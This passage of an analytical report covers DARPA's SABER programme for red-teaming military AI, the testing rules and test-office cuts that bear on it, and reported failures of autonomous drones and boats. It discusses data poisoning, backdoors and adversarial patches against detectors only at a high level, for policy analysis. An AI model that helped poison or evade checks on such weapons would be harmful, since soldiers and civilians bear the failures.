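The second exercise uses a rotary-wing drone, which flies reconnaissance or strike missions without direct human control. It has an ordinary camera and perhaps a thermal one. The red team tries to make its missions fail. Bastian chose two systems that differ in viewpoint, sensors and movement, in the hope that methods effective against both will also work against new weapons.

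Each exercise lasts nine months and includes four experiments of about a week each, in the first, third, sixth and ninth months. The first experiment uses existing tools to set a baseline. The programme takes 24 months, including preparation and a final review.

### Progress by the end of 2026

DARPA told bidders to expect a start in early November 2025, but the known contracts came later. BAE Systems received $3.9 million in February 2026, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). Lockheed Martin received $4.7 million the same month, according to BidPulsar, a contract listing site. In May, Kitware (2026), a software research company, announced a two-year contract worth $4 million to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests. The three contracts total $12.6 million.

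If the 24 months began with the February contracts, the ground vehicle exercise should have started around June 2026 and should end around February 2027. The drone exercise would then finish in late 2027. If DARPA waited for Kitware, these dates would all be about three months later.

The lack of published results is weak evidence about how well the attacks work. SABER is a secret programme, and participants need DARPA's approval to publish anything. DARPA would have good reason to withhold results that showed a successful attack on a vehicle the Army wants to buy.

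SABER excludes large language models, so its results will not cover software that helps staff plan operations. DARPA told bidders to assume that the systems under attack operate independently, not in swarms. The programme's scope also excludes making these systems more resistant to attack, although the red team will tell their developers what it finds.

### One number for a successful attack

DARPA measures the red team's effectiveness with the formula

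*R* = 1 / (*θ*<sub>*P*</sub>*P* + *θ*<sub>*T*</sub>*T* + *θ*<sub>*C*</sub>*C*)

*P* is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. *T* and *C* are the time and cost of creating and delivering the attack, each scaled between 0 and 1. The weights *θ*, which add up to 1, set how much each matters. A higher *R* means a more effective red team.

Suppose an attack slows the vehicle from 30 to 15 kilometres an hour, so that *P* is 0.5. If *T* is 0.4, *C* is 0.3 and all three weights are one third, the sum in the denominator is 0.4 and *R* is 2.5.

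Very different attacks can get the same score. The table compares equal weights with weights of 0.8 for performance and 0.1 for each of the other two.

| | *P* | *T* | *C* | *R*, equal weights | *R*, mostly performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack that halves the speed | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 2.50 | 2.13 |
| Slow, expensive attack that stops the vehicle | 0 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 2.50 | 8.33 |
| Quick, cheap attack with no effect | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.50 | 1.22 |
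| No attack | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3.00 | 1.25 |

With equal weights, a red team that made no attack would score better than one that halved the vehicle's speed. DARPA would be very unlikely to count that as a success, and it says the formula should be used to show trade-offs between attacks, not to pick a single winner. But the example shows that *R* is hard to interpret unless DARPA also reports *P*, *T* and *C*.

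The programme's targets have the same weakness. DARPA wants *R* to rise by 10% over the baseline in the third month of each exercise, 20% in the sixth and 40% in the ninth. With a baseline of 2.5, the ninth-month target would be 3.5. The red team could reach it by cutting *T* from 0.4 to 0.2 and *C* from 0.3 to 0.15, without slowing the vehicle any further. Cheaper and faster attacks help an attacker, but a commander would want to know that they did no more damage than before.

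Scores from the two exercises will not be directly comparable either. DARPA may change the weights from one exercise to the next, and it will decide how to scale time and cost only after each baseline experiment. Bastian's briefing also calls 1/*R* a proxy for operational security risk, which is confusing because a lower 1/*R* means a more effective attack and therefore a higher risk to the system.

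Other information disappears before anyone calculates *R*. A *P* of 0.5 could mean that the vehicle drove at half speed in every run, or that it drove normally in half of the runs and did not move in the rest. A vehicle that drove quickly towards the wrong soldiers would also score well on average speed. A drone that finds no target and one that attacks a friendly truck may both count as failed missions, although the second failure is far worse and an enemy with a good backdoor might try to cause it.

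Small samples add uncertainty. If the drone completes eight out of ten missions normally and four out of ten under attack, *P* is 0.5. Even if the attack had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least that large in the red team's favour in about one comparison out of 12. A week may allow dozens of short flights, but probably not dozens for every combination of weather, attack and access level.

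### What the rules require

The main binding rule on American autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires cybersecurity and protection against tampering in proportion to the harm that an unintended attack or loss of control could cause. Weapons must also work as expected against enemies who adapt and use realistic countermeasures. If developers change a weapon after its operational tests, it needs further testing.

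These clauses are broad enough to cover poisoned data and adversarial patches, but they do not specify how many attacks to try or what failure rate is acceptable, so two programmes could comply after very different tests. The Federation of American Scientists noted in 2012 that the first version of the directive, issued that year, listed enemy cyberattacks among the causes of failure. Testing under the clauses on hacking therefore has a longer history than testing for attacks on models.

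The directive, as quoted by the National Academies, also has the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who heads the Pentagon's independent test office, evaluate whether weapons have met standards for rigorous testing "in realistic operational conditions, including potential adversary action". This applies only to weapons under the office's oversight.

The January 2023 version of the directive was still the latest in March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon until early September to update it. CSIS reports that the memorandum also orders a yearly review, which puts the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. No updated text is public, so the 2023 clauses remain the best guide to the requirements a weapon has to meet.

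The 2026 defence law also orders a Pentagon-wide AI security policy and security requirements for contractors. Both could eventually lead to specific tests, but neither order sets a pass mark.

Allied rules are similarly general. The British Ministry of Defence's mandatory AI policy, JSP 936 of 2024, covers security and testing throughout a system's life. NATO members agreed in 2021 that military AI should be tested for safety, security and robustness, but their principles are political commitments and leave certification to NATO or national procedures. The European Union's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes.

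### Cuts to the independent test office

Congress created the Pentagon's operational test office in 1983, after scandals over weapons that had failed in tests or in combat. The armed services run most tests, but the office checks whether the tests are adequate and reports independently to the defence secretary and Congress. A service that wants a new drone is therefore not the only judge of whether it works.

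Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth's memorandum of 27 May 2025, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), limited the office to 30 civilians and 15 military staff and ended its contractor support within a week. Hegseth wrote that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions that the law did not require and that slowed the delivery of weapons to troops. He expected the changes to save more than $300 million a year.

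Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (2025) reported that former officials were divided about the effect of the staff cut. They thought the office's second opinions might get worse, but that safety might not suffer. This is plausible because the services still have their own testers, but it is less reassuring for AI security, where the services have no established tests for a second office to check.

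A year later, US government auditors found that the office had become less able to oversee testing, though some of its procedures were simpler. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports their finding that the office's civilian posts fell from 126, of which 106 were filled, to 30. Staff told the auditors that they had to cover more programmes, or programmes in fields they did not know. One gap was in electronic warfare, one of the four skills that SABER combines.

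The office has since recovered somewhat. A breakdown in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), which apparently leaves out some of the 126 posts, shows the following:

| | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian posts listed | 89 | 30 | 45 |
| Of these, cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |

The number of programmes under oversight fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. The cuts do not explain the whole drop, because the Pentagon had cancelled or merged some of the programmes. The number of programmes per cyber post also fell, from about 27 to 19. This does not necessarily mean that oversight improved, because a post may be empty or held by someone new, and the office no longer oversees the programmes it removed from the list.

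More immediately, losing contractors left the office's staff unable to use its central collection of the Pentagon's raw test data for about two months. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research organisation, had managed that data. Testers need the old test images and scores to tell whether a retrained detector has become worse at something its predecessor did well.

Criticism from Congress has been sharper. In a letter to Hegseth published in August 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren and other members of the armed services committees called the cuts reckless and asked him to reverse them (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). They noted that the 2026 defence law requires the secretary to request enough money for the office to do its work. The Pentagon had also missed a deadline to tell Congress how the cuts affected testing, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to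 field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Warren is a political opponent of the administration, but most of the letter's figures come from the auditors, who made no formal recommendations.

The cuts could also affect what happens to SABER's results. In March 2025, two months before Hegseth ordered the cuts, DARPA named the test office first among the organisations it expected to take over the programme's methods. With nine cyber posts, the office might still be able to adopt a finished toolkit, especially if U.S. Cyber Command and the Army's testers, also on DARPA's list, do much of the work. But running attacks on vehicles and drones takes more people than reviewing reports of such attacks, and SABER's own exercises need several companies as well as government laboratories.

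Outsiders will find it harder to judge whether the office manages this. The letter says that by 31 July 2026 the Pentagon had removed all of the office's unclassified annual reports from its website. For decades, these reports had been one of the few public sources on whether a particular weapon had passed its tests. The law requires an unclassified version for Congress whenever the full report is restricted.

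## Does fielding military AI faster make it less secure or less reliable?

Faster fielding can put insecure software into soldiers' hands, but it can also remove known weaknesses sooner. The best-documented case is NGC2, a US Army command system. Soldiers were already trying out an early version when an Army official warned that any user could open all of its data. The Army says it repaired most of the faults within weeks. Autonomous boats and drones have also failed in trials and in war. When a cause has been reported, it is usually faulty software, faulty parts or jamming. Nobody has published a comparison of similar systems fielded quickly and slowly, so both sides rely on individual cases and on reasoning about how updates work.

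### The lesson of wartime radar

Zhang and colleagues compare military AI with radio and radar in the Second World War, when each side kept finding ways to defeat the other's equipment. In July 1943, for example, British bombers over Hamburg dropped strips of foil that filled German radar screens with false echoes. Zhang and colleagues conclude that it mattered how quickly each side noticed that the enemy had defeated a device, took it out of use and issued a new one. They expect both sides' AI to fail often in a war, and the side that reacts faster to have the advantage.

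This argument can hold even if faster development produces a less accurate detector. Suppose the enemy needs 60 days to find a trick that cuts each new detector's success rate to 30%. A detector that finds 90% of trucks but takes two years to replace would average about 35% over those two years. One that finds 70%, but that developers can replace two weeks after the trick appears, would average about 62%.

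Slow development does not guarantee security either. The weapons that American test teams took control of between 2012 and 2017 came from the Pentagon's slow, traditional purchasing system. Dan Driscoll, the secretary of the Army, says in the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026) that the biggest risk to national security is "not moving fast enough", rather than moving too fast. Zach Kramer of Anduril, which leads work on NGC2, says in Washington Technology's *Army to test next-gen C2 prototype for the second time* (2025) that his company releases software and improves it in steps instead of waiting to build "some sort of perfect system". Both men are defending their own programme, but the radar comparison supports them.

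The comparison is weakest on how easily an attack is noticed. A radar operator could see that false echoes had filled the screen, but when an AI detector misses a truck, its output looks the same as it would for an empty road. Noticing an attack on AI may require luck, spot checks or statistical alerts. Zhang and colleagues also expect retraining people to take weeks, even after new software has gone out. An army could therefore release updates every few days and still react slowly to attacks.

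### "Speed wins": the strategy of January 2026

The Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, ordered the military to field AI faster in a strategy dated 9 January. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how well an AI system's behaviour matches what its users intend. He wants units to try AI in the field, report back within days and receive updates "faster than the enemy can adapt".

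The strategy also changes how the Pentagon approves software. An authorisation to operate, or ATO, is the formal decision that a system is secure enough to run on military networks. Hegseth lists ATOs among the "blockers" the department must eliminate, along with obstacles in testing, certification, contracting and data sharing. In a speech quoted by Air University, he said such barriers are "now treated as operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences".

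The strategy keeps authorizations to operate but orders "rapid" reciprocity, which means that one part of the Pentagon accepts another's approval instead of repeating the review. This saves time and sacrifices little scrutiny if both offices would have used the same checklist, but it sacrifices more if their reviews would have been independent. Two independent reviewers who each miss a certain flaw 30% of the time would both miss it only 9% of the time. The second office may also connect the software to a different network, which the first had no reason to examine.

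A new Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law, so it cannot waive the security rules that Congress wrote into the 2026 defence law. Directive 3000.09, which requires realistic testing of autonomous weapons, is department policy rather than law, and the strategy leaves open whether the board could waive parts of it.

Another order requires the department's AI office to arrange for the newest commercial models to reach the armed forces within 30 days of their public release, and future contracts must treat this as a main criterion. The deadline applies to general-purpose models from large AI companies, not to the small detectors on drones. Even so, 30 days is a short time to check a large model for hidden behaviour.

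Hegseth also ordered measurements of how quickly projects deploy AI, how much people use it and how it affects missions. The unclassified text includes no order to measure how often an update makes a system worse, or how long units take to notice that the enemy has defeated a model. That delay may matter more than deployment speed if the radar comparison holds. A project manager whose ranking depends on speed and impact has little reason to spend a week looking for a flaw that may not exist.

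### The case for delay

An update can repair one fault and cause another. A detector retrained to find trucks under a new kind of cage may start to miss ordinary trucks or mistake buses for trucks. If testing takes a week and a new version appears every three days, testers have to skip versions or approve them on partial evidence.

Haste also encourages weak access control. Giving every user access to all the data takes a few minutes, whereas working out who needs which data can take weeks. The shortcut is hard to reverse once people rely on it, and it gives an intruder with one stolen password far more to read or change. The intruders in the Air Force's Cloud One platform apparently stayed for months, so an enemy can still exploit a fault that developers plan to fix next month.

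A failure may cause a longer delay than the test that would have prevented it. razomua.media's *Ukraine Rejects Anduril Drones Over Technical Problems* reports that Ukraine's security service, the SBU, stopped using Anduril's Altius attack drones in 2024 because they often lost contact under Russian jamming and missed their targets. The SBU lost whatever use it might have had from a working version. Anduril says its drones hit a significant number of Russian targets, and Britain still announced a £30 million contract in March 2025 to send more Altius drones to Ukraine's navy (DroneXL, 2025).

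Frequent updates can also outpace legal review. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires member countries to determine whether a new weapon would violate international law. The United States has not joined the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own rules. For a weapon that picks targets with a detector, the answer may depend on how often the detector mistakes a civilian vehicle for a military one, and retraining can change that rate. If a review took 30 days and a new version replaced the old one every 14, each version would be out of use before its review was finished.

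Lawyers could instead approve limits, such as a maximum error rate in identifying buses and ambulances, and let developers release any version that stays within them. Someone would still have to test each version. The problem is still theoretical, as no government has publicly withdrawn a weapon because retraining had made its legal review out of date.

### NGC2 and the September 2025 memo

Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) is the US Army's replacement for separate systems that manage artillery, supplies and airspace. Its four layers are radio and satellite links, computers, a shared pool of data, and applications, some of which use AI. In July 2025 the Army awarded Anduril a $100 million contract to build a prototype with partners including the software company Palantir. According to Anduril, the prototype was working in a battlefield test eight weeks later.

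*Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’*, a Reuters story on BNN Bloomberg, summarises an internal memo of 5 September about the prototype's security. Gabriele Chiulli, the Army official responsible for authorising the prototype, wrote in it that any authorised user could open every application and all the data, regardless of clearance, and that the system did not log what users did. It also ran other companies' applications that the Army had not assessed. One of these had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 flaws that still needed assessment. Chiulli thought the Army had to treat the platform as "very high risk" because an enemy was very likely to gain lasting, undetectable access.

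The flaw counts are a poor measure of the danger, because scanning software reports many flaws that no attacker can use. The missing access controls and logs were more serious, because one stolen login could have exposed everything on the platform, and investigators could not have found out afterwards what the thief had read.

Chiulli attributed part of the problem to speed. According to the memo, there "seems to be a rush to get capabilities into the system" without proper oversight (quoted in Pomerleau, *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*).

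Anduril called the memo "an outdated snapshot" and said it had already dealt with the concerns in the normal course of development. Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform. Even if true, this does not answer the complaint about access, which concerned the combined system. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's superior, told Reuters (2025) that developers had fixed many of the problems within days or weeks and that only one application still had some vulnerabilities. All three replies come from organisations with a stake in the programme, and no outside tester has published a check of the repairs.

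### From two divisions to the whole Army

The Army continued the trials after Chiulli's memo, holding exercises almost every month and asking soldiers what to change. According to GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026), the Army's test command found in early 2026 that the radio and satellite links were resilient, although the exercise had not strained them fully. The command put off reviewing the system's vulnerabilities until future events. The U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026) reports that a larger exercise in May included cyber and electronic attacks modelled on real threats, but the Army has not published how the system performed.

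The largest trial was a July exercise in the Mojave Desert with about 10,000 soldiers. DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026) describes overheating hardware, fairly frequent connection problems and applications that lacked some of the data soldiers needed. Troops cooled antennas with T-shirts soaked in iced water. The division's commander, Major General Patrick Ellis, called the system "ready, but not done", and troops found the live tracking of friendly positions useful.

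Security had changed since the memo. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* reports that the Army now scans and reviews every application before it enters the system, and keeps scanning it in use. During recent tests, monitoring software detected unusual behavior in one application and isolated it while investigators looked for signs of an attack. Axios does not report what they found. Army leaders told Axios that cybersecurity had shaped the platform from the beginning, which is hard to reconcile with a prototype that let every user open everything.

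A security measure can make a system less secure if it is too hard to use. An earlier version of the tablet software made soldiers type long passwords repeatedly while wearing combat gloves in moving vehicles. People who find a login unbearable tend to share passwords or leave devices unlocked. Commanders had the companies redesign the software so that a soldier logs in once while other checks run in the background. A laboratory test might never have revealed the problem.

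The Army then began to expand the system. In September III Armored Corps became the first unit to replace an older network with NGC2 under a new fielding process (Lawrence, *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities*, 2026). In October the Army awarded Anduril a contract worth up to $1.8 billion (Lawrence, *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years*, 2026). The Army tentatively aims to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal 2032. GAO criticised it for lacking a unit-by-unit schedule and a total cost estimate for this. Congress had already shown similar doubts. Defense Daily's *Lawmakers Seek To Fence Off Half Of NGC2 Funding* reports that the final defence bill for 2026 would hold back half of the programme's money until the Army explained its plans for testing and fielding.

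The Army is also starting Project Gatekeeper to approve software faster, according to Lawrence (2026), in *Army to launch Project Gatekeeper*. AI will examine companies' code in an isolated environment before it reaches the network. This could shorten the wait for a supplier whose code is sound, but a poisoned model could still pass because its code may have no flaws.

### What a command network can teach about weapons

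The NGC2 case is good evidence for finding faults early. Chiulli reported them while the Army was still testing a prototype, when changing access permissions affected few users. A review after 15 divisions and corps had adopted the system would have interrupted far more people. But the early trial helped partly because an official was responsible for examining the prototype and had the standing to call it unsafe. The January strategy puts pressure on this kind of review. If the Army had skipped it to save time, soldiers' feedback might have led to better passwords and antennas without anyone noticing the missing logs.

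The case does not show that speed caused the faults. A slower team might have built access controls first, or it might have made the same mistakes and found them later.

It is also weak evidence about autonomous weapons. Missing permissions and faulty code are ordinary software problems that an expert can find by inspection and fix from a central office, but when a detector misses trucks under a certain type of camouflage net, there is no faulty line of code to find. Some soldiers in the Mojave kept whiteboard maps in case their tablets failed, but a drone that has lost its link and is steering into the wrong vehicle has no backup. No published NGC2 test covers poisoned training data or adversarial patches, and trials by friendly troops would reveal such attacks only if a red team carried them out.

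### Drones and boats that failed

The public record of autonomous vehicles contains several failures with different causes:

| Date | What happened | Reported cause |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Altius drones lost contact and missed targets in Ukraine | Russian jamming |
| May 2025 | More than a dozen US Navy drone boats stopped during an exercise off California | Anduril's Lattice software rejected their inputs |
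| Mid-2025 | A drone boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the boat towing it | Software failures and human error |
| July 2025 | A drone boat hit another that had stalled | Software failures and human error |
| November 2025 | Two Altius drones crashed in US Air Force tests | Not reported |
| September 2026 | An underwater drone broke down near the Strait of Hormuz and Iran took it | "Defective", without details |

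The boats stopped in May 2025 while the Navy was trying to launch 30 of them. Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, a blog post that relies on the Wall Street Journal, says that crews spent the night towing them to shore because the stopped boats endangered other vessels. The software may have been designed to stop the boats when it received an input it could not accept. Stopping was probably safer than carrying on, but in a battle it would have left the boats as stationary targets. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely, but four sailors criticised the company in a follow-up report, which is unusual for such documents.

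Reuters investigated the two other boat accidents. In July, officials were trying to fix a software problem on a stalled boat when another ran into its side, jumped over the deck and landed back in the water. Weeks earlier, the captain of a support boat had ended up in the water when the vessel it was towing accelerated. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that communication had broken down between the boats' own systems and the autonomy software, which came from another company. Rapid assembly typically carries this risk, because each company's part can pass its own tests before anyone has tested enough combinations of parts. The Pentagon paused a contract worth almost $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied some of the control software. L3Harris said it stood behind its product's safety. The boats' makers, Saronic and BlackSea, declined to comment.

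An Anduril spokesperson told Reuters that the incidents were "isolated examples" among hundreds of tests in which the company deliberately pushes its systems to the limit, and that its Altius drone had flown more than 2,000 hours. Deliberately testing to the limit is a reasonable defence of the crashes in Air Force tests, but it applies less well to a Navy exercise where other vessels were at risk, and not at all to failures in combat. The flight hours do not establish how reliable the drone is without the total number of crashes.

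Some failures, such as overheated antennas in the Mojave, had little to do with AI. When a small Ghost X reconnaissance drone crashed, Anduril blamed a rotor and said it had fixed the problem, according to DroneXL, while an Army officer said the drone still needed better power management in extreme cold. A faster schedule leaves fewer winters and summers in which to find such faults.

The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* reports that Ukrainian troops found Anduril's Ghost drones also struggled when Russia jammed satellite navigation. In these cases, early use revealed a weakness that a test range with mild jamming would have missed, but soldiers at war bore the consequences.

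Russia had similar trouble with its drones. The Institute for the Study of War describes combat footage from January 2024 in which a Lancet locked on to an armoured vehicle, then turned aside at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. A Ukrainian manufacturer that had tested automatic guidance for almost two years said in May 2025 that the guidance was still "raw" and struggled to follow moving targets. Both armies turned to drones that trail an optical fibre, which jammers cannot affect. This gave them a working weapon sooner than waiting for better AI would have, so an army in a hurry may do better to field something simpler.

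The underwater drone lost in September 2026 shows how a breakdown can become a security problem. It was an older model of Anduril's Dive-LD, which cost around $2.5 million in 2024 and was among the systems the Pentagon had chosen for rapid mass production. A US military spokesman said the drone had malfunctioned more than a day before Iran announced its capture, had collected no sensitive data and carried no classified sonar or radar (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. military’s Anduril Dive-LD drone was ‘dead in the water’*). He did not mention its software, which Iran can now examine if the memory survived and the encryption is weak.

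None of the reports on these incidents attributes them to hacking, which is some evidence that ordinary faults have so far been the bigger problem. But investigators need good records to tell a fault from an attack. If a boat rejects its commands, a programming error and a tampered file can look the same from the shore. The first NGC2 prototype lacked logs, which would have made it difficult to tell them apart.

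### Successes and continued buying

Some projects have also succeeded. Fletcher (2026) reports in *US Navy partners with Anduril to develop XL underwater vessel* that Anduril won a place in a Navy programme after completing the longest demonstration so far of a very large underwater drone. The shipbuilder HII announced in August that a small autonomous boat had completed a Pentagon prototype project (Seapower Magazine's *HII/MetalCraft Marine Autonomous ROMULUS USV with HII Autonomy*, 2026). Neither result shows how a vessel performs against an enemy who jams it or tries to deceive its sensors.

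Companies announce successes, while failures often come out through leaked videos and anonymous sources, so published cases can't be used to calculate a failure rate. US auditors, who have access to more evidence, concluded that the Navy must improve how it develops autonomous systems (Ceder, *US Navy must improve process for developing autonomous systems, watchdog says*, 2026). Three months later, the Navy chose three companies to build 30 medium-sized uncrewed vessels for around $40 million each (Ceder, *US Navy taps 3 firms to build MUSVs*, 2026). A fault that appears only after delivery would affect a fleet worth about $1.2 billion.

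### One update, step by step

Suppose Russian crews start fitting a new kind of cage to their trucks, and a Ukrainian team has to update the detector on its drones. The times below are invented but plausible.

| Step | Time | What haste can let through |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that drones miss caged trucks | 10 days | A false alarm that sets off an unnecessary update |
| Collect new footage | 3 days | Many pictures of the same few trucks, or scenes the enemy has staged |
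| Label 2,000 images | 2 days | Careless or deliberately false labels |
| Retrain | Half a day | A model that finds caged trucks but gets worse at ordinary ones |
| Test | 2 days | Any of these faults |
| Release to the drones | 1 day | A file that somebody has altered |

Rushing does the most damage in the second and third steps, because a new kind of target starts with few examples. If the team accepts the first 2,000 frames it receives and 1,500 of them come from one road, the detector may learn to recognize the road as well as the cages. At one minute per image, two people can label them all in two days. Having a second pair check every label would take another 33 hours of work but add no days, if the team can find the people. The team also has to set aside some of the new images for testing.

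The team can estimate how many trucks the drones would miss if it delayed an update for testing. Suppose the drones meet 100 trucks a day, 20 of them with cages. The old detector finds 80% of the ordinary trucks and 30% of the caged ones, or 70 trucks a day. A good update finds 70% of the caged trucks, which raises the total to 78 a day, so two days of testing means missing 16 trucks that the update would have found. A bad update finds only half of all trucks, or 20 fewer a day than the old detector. If the team needs five days to notice and go back to the old version, the drones miss 100 trucks that the old detector would have found.

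Tests that catch every bad update are worth a two-day delay when more than about 14% of updates are bad. This threshold rises to 24% if the tests catch only half of the bad updates. It would fall to about 4% for a half-day test that worked as well as the full one. A quick automatic check before every release, with longer tests for larger changes, may therefore be better than skipping tests or running all of them every time.

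The calculation counts only missed trucks. An update that makes drones attack buses does harm that no number of extra trucks hit can offset, so testing for that error makes sense even if it is rare. The calculation also assumes that the old detector still works on most targets. If nearly every truck had a cage, waiting would mean many more missed trucks.

The whole cycle takes 18.5 days, and skipping the tests would shorten it by only 11%. Noticing the problem in five days rather than ten would save more than twice as much time without letting in any bad data. The team could do this by having someone review a random sample of drone video every day and count the trucks the detector missed. The same reviews would expose a bad update sooner, and noticing one in two days rather than five would reduce the loss from 100 trucks to 40.

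The team could also send the update to one drone in ten first. A bad version would lose 10 trucks in five days instead of 100, but the trial group would meet only 10 trucks a day, so the team would need longer to tell a fault from chance. Drones that explode on their targets don't come back, and those that lose their link send no video from the last seconds, so the team would have to judge the update partly from drones that can return with recordings.
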